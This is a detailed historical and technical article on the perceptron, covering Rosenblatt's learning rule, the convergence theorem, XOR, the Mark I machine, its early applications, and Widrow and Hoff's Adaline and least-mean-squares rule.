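# The perceptron and the long delay before neural networks became useful

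## What a perceptron is and how it learns

A perceptron is a network of simple artificial neurons that learns to sort patterns, such as images of squares and circles, into classes. It learns by adjusting weights, numbers that set how strongly one neuron's signal counts in the next neuron's sum. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt first described it in 1957, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. He meant the word as a generic name for a family of networks, and it annoyed him when journalists capitalized it as if it were one machine.

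The neural networks behind today's artificial intelligence (AI) descend from this work. Although the idea dates from the 1940s and 1950s and worked in some form from the start, neural networks became the standard method of AI only in the 2010s.

The length of the delay depends on what "useful" means. Neural networks were useful in a weak sense from the 1960s, when they did a few narrow jobs in products or services. They were not useful in the stronger sense of being the method of choice for many different tasks until the 2010s. An explanation of one delay may not explain the other, so it matters which one a historian means.

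### A neuron that computes but does not learn

The artificial neuron is older than the perceptron. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts introduced it in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They assumed that a neuron either fires or stays silent. In their model, it fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active at nearly the same moment, unless any inhibitory input is active.

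Such a neuron can compute logical functions. With two excitatory inputs, it computes OR if one active input is enough to make it fire, and AND if both are needed. With one excitatory and one inhibitory input, it fires only when the first is active and the second is not. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of these neurons can compute any expression built from AND, OR and NOT, as long as the expression is false when every input is inactive. One of their examples was a small network that reproduces a known illusion, in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment and cold if it stays there.

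The network does not learn. The paper assumes that the network's structure never changes, so its designer has to work out every connection beforehand. The two men knew that real nervous systems do change, and they described learning as "an enduring change which can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma". To get around this, they proved that for any network with alterable connections, a fixed network with loops of circulating activity could behave in the same way. That was enough for their logic, but it gives no procedure by which experience could produce the right connections.

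The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a learning mechanism in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He suggested that connections between neurons strengthen with use, so that neurons that are often active together become linked into groups whose activity corresponds to an elementary idea or percept. This mechanism, later called Hebb's rule, doesn't need to be given correct answers. Rosenblatt admired the proposal but thought its definitions were too loose for a rigorous test, and he gave little weight to an inconclusive computer test by the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester and his associates.

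### Rosenblatt's network

Rosenblatt (1958) combined the two ideas in *The Perceptron*. His network has three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a "retina" and respond to light, association units each add up signals from a scattered set of retinal points, and response units give the answer. He chose much of the wiring at random because he was trying to model the brain, whose exact wiring he thought differed between individuals.

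In the simplest kind of perceptron, the connections from the retina to the association units are fixed, and training changes only the weights on the connections to the response units. It is called a single-layer network because it has one layer of learned weights, and the fixed connections are not counted.

A response unit is a threshold unit. Call its inputs x₁ to xₙ, its weights w₁ to wₙ and its threshold θ. Its output y is then

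y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

To train the unit, someone presents an example whose correct answer, the target d, is known. If y equals d, nothing changes. If not, each weight and the threshold move by one step:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + (d − y)xᵢ, and new θ = θ − (d − y).

Suppose the unit stayed silent when it should have fired. Then d − y is 1, so the weights on the active inputs rise and the threshold falls, and the same example will come closer to firing the unit next time. If the unit fired when it should have stayed silent, everything moves the other way. Weights on silent inputs stay put, since xᵢ is 0 and they played no part in the mistake. (Rosenblatt's own response units had a threshold fixed at zero. Letting θ learn is the usual modern form, and it amounts to adding one more input that is always on.)

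This rule came slightly later than 1958, the date histories often give. In the simplest system of the 1958 paper, an active association unit gains strength whether or not the answer was right, much as in Hebb's proposal, and the experimenter forces the desired response during training. The paper also describes a variant with reward and punishment, in which active units can lose strength as well as gain it. By February 1960, the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) gave separate instructions for "forced learning" and for error correction on the machine that Rosenblatt's group had built. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, then formally defined the rule as no change after a correct response and a change against the error after a wrong one.

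The difference between training by force and error correction matters when one pattern appears much more often than another. In a case that Rosenblatt analyzed in 1962, pattern A activates association units 1 and 2, and pattern B activates units 2 and 3. The sum should be positive for A and negative for B, which weights of 1, 0 and −1 would achieve. Training by force adds 1 to each active unit's weight whenever A appears and subtracts 1 whenever B appears. If A appears ten times as often as B, then after ten showings of A and one of B the weights are 10, 9 and −1. The sum for B is 9 − 1 = 8, which should be negative, and more training makes it worse. Rosenblatt's practical example was a perceptron that has to tell the letter E from the letter X at the rates at which they occur in English text. Error correction avoids this problem because it leaves the weights alone when the answer is already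 right.

### A worked example: learning AND

A unit with two inputs can use this rule to learn to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Training starts with w₁, w₂ and θ all at zero and goes through the cases repeatedly in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). The table lists every correction and omits the cases the unit answered correctly.

| Correction | Pass | Inputs | Weighted sum | Output | Target | New w₁, w₂, θ |
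| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, not above 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0, above −1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1, above 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, not above 1 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0, 1 | 1, above 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1, 0 | 2, above 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1, 1 | 1, not above 2 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 1, 0 | 2, above 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 |
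| 9 | 4 | 1, 1 | 2, not above 2 | 0 | 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0, 1 | 2, above 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 1, 2 |

The sixth pass brings no errors. The unit now fires when 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2, which happens only for (1,1).

The number of errors does not fall steadily. The third pass contains three errors, more than the first, because correcting one case often causes an error on another. The final weights are not especially good either. On a graph of the two inputs, the equation 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 describes a line that runs exactly through the point (1,0), which counts as 0 only because the sum has to exceed the threshold. A line such as x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 would leave space between itself and the points on both sides, but the rule stops at the first weights that make no errors.

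### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Although corrections can undo one another, the perceptron convergence theorem proves that the procedure ends if the two classes are linearly separable. This means that a line can divide them without error when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, or a hyperplane when there are more. The rule then makes only finitely many corrections, whatever the starting weights and the order of the examples, as long as every example keeps coming back.

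Rosenblatt published the first proof of the convergence theorem but later conceded that it was not rigorous, and several colleagues repaired it. Textbooks still use the version by Albert Novikoff, a mathematician at the Stanford Research Institute. In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963), he wrote that early statements of the theorem had been unclear enough to make "reasonable men" doubt it, and that it had since become one of the most often re-proved results in the field. He hoped that his own proof, which was about a page long, would make further proofs unnecessary.

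The proof is easier to follow if we treat the threshold as a weight of −θ on an extra input that is always 1, and write all the weights as one vector v. Each example, including the extra input, becomes a vector z, with its sign flipped if the target is 0. Both kinds of correction then consist of adding z to v, and the rule makes one only when v·z is zero or negative. R is the length of the longest z. If u is a weight vector of length 1 that classifies every example correctly, its margin γ is the smallest value of u·z over all the examples, which measures how close u comes to misclassifying one.

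Start from zero weights and suppose the rule has made k corrections.

1. Each correction adds some z to v, and u·z is at least γ. So u·v is at least kγ, and since u has length 1, v itself must be at least kγ long.
2. The squared length of v + z is |v|² + 2v·z + |z|². The middle term is never positive when a correction happens, and the last is at most R². So each correction adds at most R² to the squared length, which is therefore at most kR².
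3. Put together, k²γ² ≤ kR², which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

The length of the weight vector must grow at least in proportion to the number of corrections, but at most in proportion to the square root of that number. Both conditions can hold only up to (R/γ)² corrections, so the perceptron can make no more than that. Novikoff concluded only that the number of corrections is finite. The bound of (R/γ)² follows from his two inequalities when the weights start at zero and an error is defined as a sum on the wrong side of zero.

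For the AND problem, R² is 3 and the best possible margin has γ² = 1/17, so the bound is 51 corrections, while the rule needed ten. Rosenblatt considered his own bounds poor estimates of the real number of steps. But the bound does show that a thin gap between the classes makes a problem hard for this rule, since halving the margin quadruples the bound.

Novikoff stated that the procedure succeeds "provided such a satisfactory assignment exists". If none exists, the corrections never stop. A trainer cannot tell from continuing errors alone whether a problem is impossible or just slow to solve, because γ depends on a solution that has not yet been found.

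How often a solution exists for a simple perceptron depends on the fixed wiring in front of the learned weights. Rosenblatt proved that when there are more patterns than association units, at least one way of dividing the patterns into two classes has no solution. As the number of patterns grows further, the chance that a randomly chosen division has a solution falls toward zero. This is less damning than it sounds, since dividing squares from circles is not a random division. But the theorem does not establish which of the divisions that people care about have solutions.

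It also does not cover patterns that were not in the training set. Rosenblatt (1958), in a popular account titled *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, was optimistic about how well a perceptron would handle these. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new square or circle correctly with probability 0.85. By 1962 he was more guarded and listed poor generalization to new stimuli as one of the main deficiencies of three-layer perceptrons, along with their inability to analyze a complex scene into simpler parts.

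### XOR, and the question it leaves

The smallest problem without a solution has two inputs. Exclusive or, XOR for short, is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. For a single threshold unit to compute it, four inequalities would have to hold:

- (0,0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1,0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- (0,1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- (1,1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth inequality. Therefore no weights satisfy all four inequalities, however long the perceptron trains. On a graph, the four cases are the corners of a square. The two that should give 1 are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

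The update rule fails on XOR. If the weights start at zero and the cases come in the same order as before, the unit gets all four cases wrong in the third pass, and the four corrections cancel exactly. The fourth pass therefore starts with the same weights as the third, and every later pass repeats the same four errors.

But a network with a layer between its inputs and its output can compute XOR, and the threshold units of 1943 are enough to build one. One middle unit fires when x₁ − x₂ > 0, which means the first input is on and the second is off. Another fires when x₂ − x₁ > 0, which means the reverse. The output unit adds the outputs of these two units and fires when the sum is above 0.

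| x₁, x₂ | First middle unit | Second middle unit | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle units send (0,0) and (1,1) to the same place, and after that one line is enough to separate the classes.

Rosenblatt's 1962 book contains a proof that a perceptron with fixed association units can represent every possible classification of the images on its retina. The proof gives each possible image its own association unit. Rosenblatt added that a network with no units between its inputs and output cannot do this, and left the demonstration to the reader. The XOR proof therefore limits a single threshold unit, but not every perceptron. That distinction became important after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

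Giving the network one middle unit for every possible image is impractical. A retina of 20 by 20 points, each on or off, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 121 digits. Rosenblatt called this construction uneconomical and "of little practical interest". A usable network needs a modest number of middle units that detect the right features, and random wiring produces such units only by chance. It would be better if the network could learn the features.

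The update rule cannot train the units between input and output, now called hidden units, because it needs the difference between the target and the output for every unit whose weights it changes. The training data include targets only for the output unit. When the network gets (1,1) wrong, the data show that the final answer should have been 0, but not which hidden unit caused the error or what its output should have been. Backpropagation, the method that eventually solved this problem, came into wide use only in the 1980s.

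The rival approach in the 1950s was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols instead of training weights. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, for example, wrote programs that followed the steps of human problem solving. Rosenblatt expected that many of their results could be carried over to a more advanced perceptron. The symbolic approach is better for XOR, because a programmer can write a one-line rule that answers 1 if the inputs differ. Rosenblatt cared about cases where nobody knew how to write the rule. His examples were recognizing a man, who can take up any posture, and recognizing an ocean wave.

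## 1957-1961: what was promised and what the machine did

The public first heard of the perceptron in July 1958, when the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) held a press event in Washington to announce that it was funding Rosenblatt's work. Nobody had yet built a perceptron, so Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on an IBM 704, a $2 million computer at the Weather Bureau. The computer calculated the signals of the network's units one after another.

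The New York Times described one of the experiments. The computer received 100 squares, each at a random spot on the left or the right of its field of view. It named the correct side for 97 of them, where guessing would have scored about 50. Rosenblatt told the paper that the computer had learned the difference after 30 or 40 squares, almost the way a child learns.

The predictions were much grander than the experiment. In its first report, the Times wrote that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence" someday. The report also said that later machines would recognize people, call them by name, and instantly translate speech from one language into another. On July 13 the paper ran a follow-up headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reproduces. The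 New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

### Who made which prediction

Much of this came from Rosenblatt himself. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, which appeared in his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that there would soon be a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He thought a speech translator was one stage beyond what then seemed attainable, and that a conventional computer might help it with grammar. He imagined that perceptrons would eventually write abstracts of scientific papers, land aircraft and explore space as robot passengers.

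He was also more cautious than the newspapers. He wrote that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that the next stage might take two years or ten, and that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future". The cost of an association unit would first have to fall to a few hundredths of its cost with conventional components. Some of this caution reached readers, since the second Times report mentioned that he considered translation a difficult step.

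The remark about reproduction and consciousness is harder to trace. The Times attributed it to the Navy. Popular Science's anniversary article *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes a milder version to Rosenblatt, who supposedly claimed that it "would be possible" to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. Nothing like it appears in his own article of that summer. If he did say it, he was talking about what is possible in principle, and the Times turned this into something the Navy expected.

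The claim that the perceptron could teach itself is specific enough to check. In this kind of learning, nobody supplies the right answer, and the machine strengthens whatever response it happens to give. Rosenblatt reported in his article that a basic perceptron trained this way ended up giving the same response to everything. He wrote that he had found a proof that a modified perceptron, whose weights also decay over time, would sort its surroundings into meaningful classes. Simulations had confirmed the prediction about the basic perceptron, but those of the modified one were still under way.

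But in July the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) declared the self-teaching concept "successfully demonstrated and proven" and said that each simulation had shown a capability of "teaching itself". Other parts of the newsletter match Rosenblatt's article almost word for word, so his laboratory probably supplied the material. If so, the claim went beyond the evidence without any exaggeration by reporters. By March 1961, when he finished *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt conceded that simple perceptrons reached a useful final state through self-teaching only under exceptional conditions. He now hoped that more elaborate networks could teach themselves.

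### Why left and right was an easy test

The computer could pass the test without recognizing a square. A single threshold unit connected directly to the retina would be enough, with a weight of 1 on every point in the right half and −1 on every point in the left half. The weighted sum is positive when the square is on the right and negative when it is on the left. The same weights would work for a triangle or an ink blot.

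Shapes are harder to tell apart. Suppose that a square and a triangle cover the same number of retinal points, and that each can appear anywhere on a retina whose edges wrap around. Over all positions, each point of the square lands on each point of the retina once, so the square's weighted sums add up to the number of points in the square times the sum of all the weights. The triangle gives the same total. But if every square produced a sum above the threshold and every triangle a sum at or below it, the totals would differ, so no set of weights can separate the two shapes. Rosenblatt concluded more generally in his 1962 book that when patterns can appear anywhere, a network without association units cannot learn to tell classes of them apart.

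Association units make the task possible because each responds to a particular combination of points, but those points are in one place on the retina. Two squares that cover much the same area switch on many of the same association units, so the network treats them alike, while a square in the opposite corner may switch on entirely different ones. Rosenblatt explained that a simple perceptron that has learned to distinguish circles from triangles near the top of its retina cannot do so near the bottom until it has trained there too.

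To learn a shape, a perceptron therefore needed so many examples that any new one would nearly coincide with an old one. In 1958 Rosenblatt suggested using 100 to 200 squares in various positions and orientations. The left-or-right test avoided this problem because the two classes differed in their overlap on the retina, which was the property the network measured.

### The Mark I

ONR had said in July 1958 that a pilot machine was about a year away. By February 1960 the Mark I existed, and Hay and colleagues had written its operators' manual. The machine took in images through a modified camera, which had a 20-by-20 grid of 400 photocells in place of film. Each photocell worked a relay that was either on or off, so the machine could not register shades of grey. Neon lamps displayed the pattern it received. An operator could also bypass the camera and enter a pattern using 400 switches.

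The photocells fed 512 association units. Each unit counted the active photocells on its excitatory inputs, subtracted the active ones on its inhibitory inputs, and switched on if the difference was large enough. A program on an IBM 704 generated the random wiring and printed it, one page per unit. With all 512 units in use, each could have at most 15 inputs of each kind. Someone then had to plug in thousands of wires by hand. This was so slow, and wore out the sockets so much, that the manual advised against doing it often. Hay and colleagues pointed out that mistakes in the random wiring should themselves be random, and so would not bias the machine.

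Each association unit stored its weight as the position of a potentiometer, a variable resistor like a radio's volume knob, turned by a small electric motor. Even at full voltage, the shaft made only about a sixteenth of a turn per minute. But a response unit could react to a few thousandths of a volt, so a slight movement sometimes changed the answer. Erasing the memory took at least 20 minutes because the operator had to wait twice for the motors to fall silent.

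The machine gave its answer through eight response units, each either on or off. This allowed 256 combinations, though using all of them would have required many more association units. Each association unit had only one weight, so operators usually divided the 512 association units among the responses an experiment needed.

For error correction, the operator showed the machine a pattern, noted which response units were wrong and closed a switch for each one. The motors then adjusted the weights of the active association units, and the operator checked every few seconds whether the answer had changed. A slide projector could automate forced training. Light through a hole punched in each slide fell on the top row of photocells and set the response units to the desired answer.

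The laboratory first showed the Mark I to the public in June 1960. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1960), the machine identified all 26 letters of the alphabet in a single typeface without error, after 40 exposures to each letter. When the researchers added other typefaces, it was right 79% of the time. At that rate, a page of 2,000 characters would contain about 400 errors.

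The machine could learn even when some of the answers it was given were wrong. In one experiment, the trainer deliberately gave the wrong answer 30% of the time while teaching it to tell E from X. After somewhat longer training than usual, it classified the test patterns without error. Random dots over the letters lowered its accuracy, but it still did better than chance.

ONR's account of the machine was much more sober than the one it had published two years earlier. Rosenblatt said the Mark I could do only the simplest pattern recognition tasks and was of scientific interest for its principles rather than its performance. His colleagues added that nobody had yet shown perceptrons would be economical.

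### Letters, ships and aircraft

The Mark I's error rates are clearest in experiments on aerial photographs, a field in which the CIA also tried out the perceptron. Albert Murray, an engineer at the Cornell laboratory, presented the experiments in March 1961 in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*. ONR paid for the work. Murray hoped for a machine that would scan large numbers of mostly uninteresting photographs for one kind of object, which would have to ignore nearly everything else as well as find its targets.

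He began with letters. The target was X, and the others were A, E, K, N, O, R, S, T and U. All were upright and the same size, but they could appear anywhere in view. Later tests used simple shapes, then silhouettes based on aerial photographs.

| Target | Other patterns | Targets detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter X | Nine other letters | 10 of 10 (100%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
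| X-shaped cross | Circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 78 of 78 (100%) | 33 of 200 (17%) |
| Circle | Cross, square, triangle, lines, dots | 79 of 79 (100%) | 57 of 199 (29%) |
| Ship in clutter | Clutter alone | 20 of 24 (83%) | 3 of 24 (12%) |
| Aircraft in revetment | Aircraft alone, empty revetment, sheds and trenches | 11 of 12 (92%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

The machine detected every X, but only 10 of the 63 letters it picked out were X's. It mistook E and O for X every time, but mistook K only once in ten tests, even though K's diagonal strokes make it look more like an X to a person. Its confusions between simple shapes made more sense. The machine trained on circles responded to 17 of 24 squares, which look much like circles on a coarse grid.

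Murray tried two ways to reduce false alarms. One was to project each pattern in four neighboring positions and combine the four responses. For the cross, this cut the false alarm rate from 27% to 3%. It worked less well for the circle, where false alarms fell from 47% to 33% but the machine now missed two circles out of six.

The other remedy was negative training, in which the machine also learned not to respond to a few of the other shapes. With both remedies, it detected all six crosses and raised no false alarms in 30 tests. But negative training reduced detection when a second shape or a background shared the field of view. With a single look at each pattern, detection of the circle fell from 91% to 50% as false alarms fell from 43% to 10%. For the cross, detection fell from 93% to 65% and false alarms rose. Murray thought that repeated rounds of training could largely prevent the loss,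 since these machines had received only one.

The ship and aircraft results look better than the letter results, but the tests were narrower. Reduced to 400 on-off points, an ordinary aerial photograph became what Murray called "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". He therefore based his slides on tracings of the photographs, filled in as solid silhouettes. For the ship test, a second projector added clutter, either dots or hatched lines. The silhouettes could appear anywhere in view but were always the same way up.

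More importantly, Murray tested the machine on the single ship pattern he had trained it on. The 83% is therefore the rate at which half of the Mark I, the only part he used here, detected that silhouette against a messy background. We can infer very little from it about whether the machine would have recognized a different ship. All three false alarms came from the hatched lines, which the machine mistook for the ship in a quarter of the tests where they appeared alone.

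In the aircraft test, the target was a plane inside a revetment, the embankment that protects a parked aircraft. The machine correctly rejected empty revetments and a group of sheds and trenches, and both false alarms came from aircraft outside a revetment. The result is respectable for such crude equipment, but 11 successes in 12 tests are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. A false alarm rate of 6% is also high for the job Murray had in mind. If one view in a thousand contained the target, the machine would raise about 60 false alarms for every real find.

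Murray also tested a regular grid of dots, similar to a field of storage tanks seen from above. This time he rotated the grid by up to 90 degrees in training as well as in the tests. The machine recognized the full grid in all 20 tests at its original size, but in only 8 of 20 when he shrank it to 60%. Light clutter did not lower its score, but the hatched lines reduced it to 4 of 20.

Murray concluded that the perceptron had potential for photo interpretation. The easiest improvement would be to add shades of grey, so that the machine could receive actual photographs. He recognized that the machine would then have to separate an object from its surroundings, which was a much harder problem. He expected this to need a hierarchy of detectors, starting with simple features such as edges, and believed that engineers could build one into successors to the Mark I.

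### The dispute over publicity

Some of Rosenblatt's critics thought he was a showman. One scientist, whom the historian Pamela McCorduck quoted without naming, called him "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". The scientist said the perceptron might be capable of fantastic things, but that Rosenblatt's work didn't prove it. The computer scientist W. W. Bledsoe agreed that Rosenblatt irritated many people, but said he charmed at least as many, including Bledsoe himself.

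Rosenblatt partly blamed the newspapers for the hostility to the perceptron. In the preface to his 1962 book, he compared them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited the Tulsa, Oklahoma, headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". He also admitted that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigor, and said that people had misunderstood his aim. A perceptron, he wrote, was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition".

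Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the project's funding at ONR and took part in the press event, defended the publicity in an interview years later. He said that many people at MIT, where the perceptron's leading critic Marvin Minsky worked, believed Rosenblatt mainly wanted press coverage, but that this was untrue. He argued that a government agency has to publicize good work because the public has a right to know about it and because publicity leads to more support. The Cornell laboratory had welcomed the attention too.

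Yovits's argument justifies holding a press event, but not announcing that a machine has taught itself while the relevant simulations are still running. Rosenblatt's own claims also weaken his complaint that people mistook a brain model for an invention. In his 1958 article he had promised translators and automatic pilots, and in 1959 he described the perceptron as "a machine which is capable of having original ideas". The newspapers mostly repeated his predictions about reading, speech and translation but left out the qualifications.

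The critics were right that the evidence in 1958 fell far short of the forecasts. The suggestion that Rosenblatt hid his machine's faults is harder to defend, because he gave specialists a long list of them.

### What Rosenblatt said was missing

*Principles of Neurodynamics* lists five main deficiencies of simple perceptrons. They generalize poorly and fail to break a scene into parts. They might also have to be enormous, take too long to learn, and depend too much on a trainer who already knows the answers.

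To show how bad the problem of size could get, Rosenblatt considered a perceptron that has to add a million digits. A simple perceptron would have to represent every possible sequence of a million digits, of which there are 10^1,000,000. A machine that took in one digit at a time and kept a running total would need only about 100 million states. Similarly, a large enough perceptron could learn to imitate any digital computer, but only if its training covered every possible program. It would not learn the computer's logic, and would probably fail on any program left out of its training.

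He thought that extra layers, or connections between association units, could largely fix all of these deficiencies except the inability to analyze a scene. The book closes with fifteen open problems. Nobody had a theory of how quickly error correction learns, or an efficient way to train connections deeper in the network. The two problems that baffled him most were how a perceptron could separate a figure from its background and recognize abstract relations, such as the spatial relation between two objects.

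His list of likely applications was much shorter than in 1958. He had dropped translation, and the list now contained reading machines, the recognition of clearly separated spoken words, and an "extremely limited" ability to recognize pictures or objects against simple backgrounds.

The Mark I's hardware was another obstacle. Rosenblatt called its motor-driven weights and hand-plugged wiring "intolerable solutions for very large systems". Groups at Aeronutronic, a division of Ford, and at the Stanford Research Institute had already developed magnetic devices that could replace the motors, while researchers at Cornell University were trying an electrochemical device.

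## 1960-1967: attempts at practical machines and at training more layers

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had the sort of work that Murray had hoped to give the perceptron. Analysts at its National Photographic Interpretation Center searched film from spy planes and satellites by eye. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2023) used declassified documents to reconstruct how the center studied the perceptron from 1963 to 1966.

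### The CIA's photographs

The center's director, Arthur Lundahl, said his staff had worked about 200,000 hours of overtime in the building they left at the start of 1963, and the film was piling up faster every year. In August 1960, the first successful Corona satellite mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 28 U-2 flights before it, though in less detail. During and after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, low-flying aircraft made 168 more flights in under 25 days, often over the same sites.

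In March 1963, Lundahl asked his head of research, John Cain, whether the center should support the perceptron. Cain wanted a machine to do the dull work of confirming that nothing had changed at a site and going through repeated pictures of the same place. A machine that identified what analysts could ignore would have saved a great deal of time, but only if it almost never missed anything, and Murray's machine had missed 4 of 24 ships.

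Cain's staff accepted that perceptrons and similar machines could probably make fine distinctions between images. But by June 1963 they had recorded the main obstacle, which was that something else first had to bring every image to a standard scale and orientation. Most of the development work on such machines was by then about that step.

Changes in size or heading cause a perceptron the same trouble as changes in position. If an aircraft can appear in 10 sizes and 36 headings, a trainer needs 360 versions of it for each position in the frame, or 36,000 versions for 100 positions. Scale is easier to handle than heading because an analyst can work it out from the camera's height and lens, whereas the heading is unknown until the machine has found the aircraft.

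In January 1966, the center awarded its first contract for automatic target recognition that excluded the perceptron. The justification listed four more promising systems but described every system so far as having "serious deficiencies" for operational use. One of the four was Minos II, a learning network from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), so the center had not rejected learning machines in general. O'Connor quotes no document that explains why the center dropped the perceptron. The most likely reason, by inference, is the problem of scale and orientation. The Mark I went to the Smithsonian Institution in 1967.

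### Adaline and the least-mean-squares rule

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his student Marcian Hoff came to learning machines from engineering and had little interest in modeling the brain. In 1959 they devised a learning rule for a unit they called Adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron". According to *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990), Widrow and Hoff worked independently of Rosenblatt and published a few months after him, in 1960.

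An Adaline is a threshold unit whose inputs and output are usually +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, with the threshold treated as the weight on an extra input. The important difference is where the rule measures the error. Rosenblatt's rule compares the target with the unit's final output, while Widrow and Hoff's compares it with the weighted sum s before the threshold acts. If the target is d, the error is e = d − s, and the rule is

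new wᵢ = wᵢ + αexᵢ/|x|².

Here |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs, and α, usually between 0.1 and 1, is the fraction of the error e that one step removes. The step removes exactly this fraction because it changes the weighted sum by αe|x|²/|x|², which is αe.

Suppose the inputs are +1 (the constant input), +1 and −1, the target is +1, and α is 0.5. The table shows how the weights change as the same example comes up three times.

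| Showing | Weights | Weighted sum | Error | Size of step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

By the second showing the sum is positive, so the answer is right and Rosenblatt's rule would leave the weights unchanged. Widrow and Hoff's rule still adjusts them to move the sum closer to 1. This tends to leave some space between the examples and the dividing line, which Rosenblatt's rule does not do.

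Widrow and Hoff used the rule for several months before they realized that its steps go in the direction that reduces the average squared error fastest. They then named it the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule.

But minimizing the squared error does not always minimize the number of mistakes. Take a unit with one ordinary input that should answer −1 when the input is −1 or 0, and +1 when it is 1 or 10. Any cutoff between 0 and 1 would classify all four inputs correctly. But the straight line with the smallest total squared error is about 0.16x − 0.39, which gives −0.23 at x = 1, the wrong side of zero. The point at 10 is easy to classify, but reducing its large squared error shifts the line enough to misclassify the point at 1.

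The convergence theorem guarantees that Rosenblatt's rule will separate classes that are linearly separable, but LMS has no such guarantee. When the classes are not linearly separable, LMS has the advantage because it stays near a reasonable compromise, while Rosenblatt's rule often misses even a fairly good one. This case is more common for engineers working with noisy measurements. LMS also accepts any number as a target, not just a yes or a no.

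The two laboratories were rivals. Widrow once took an Adaline the size of a small suitcase to Cornell and solved a small problem with it in front of Rosenblatt and his students. By Widrow's account, Rosenblatt's group had great trouble solving the same problem with the Mark I. He thought the Mark I's random wiring broke up whatever structure a pattern had, but he could never persuade Rosenblatt.

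An Adaline and a perceptron's response unit can solve exactly the same problems, provided both have an input that is always on. Rosenblatt (1963) published a proof of this by his colleagues Carl Kesler and George Nagy in *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*. Replacing every −1 input with a 0 changes the threshold that the unit needs, but the same weights still work.

Kesler and Nagy also compared learning speeds for the two ways of coding the inputs, using Rosenblatt's correction rule for both. The +1 and −1 coding needed 58% as many passes through the examples as the other coding when four of five inputs were on, but 20% more when one of five was on.

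### One neuron on a telephone line

Widrow had his greatest practical success by leaving out the threshold to make an adaptive filter. Its inputs are successive samples of a signal, such as the voltage on a wire, and its output is their weighted sum. LMS adjusts the weights so that the sum follows a target signal.

Telephone engineers had two uses for this. A telephone line smears each pulse of data into the pulses that follow, and every line does so differently. An adaptive equalizer in the receiving modem learns weights that undo the smearing on whichever line it is connected to. Widrow later said that this let a line carry about four times as much data. An adaptive echo canceller receives the outgoing speech, learns to predict its echo, and subtracts it. In 1967, Widrow's own group published work on antennas that learned to become less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal.

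It is harder to say when any of this became a product. Robert Lucky and his team at Bell Laboratories published their work on adaptive equalizers in 1965 and 1968. Widrow and Lehr wrote that this work led to "major commercial applications" in modems and echo cancellers, but did not date the first one. In 1988, Widrow and Winter reported in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition* that all high-speed modems used adaptive equalizers and that echo cancellers were still being installed on telephone and satellite links. From these accounts, the first sale can only be placed between the mid-1960s and 1988.

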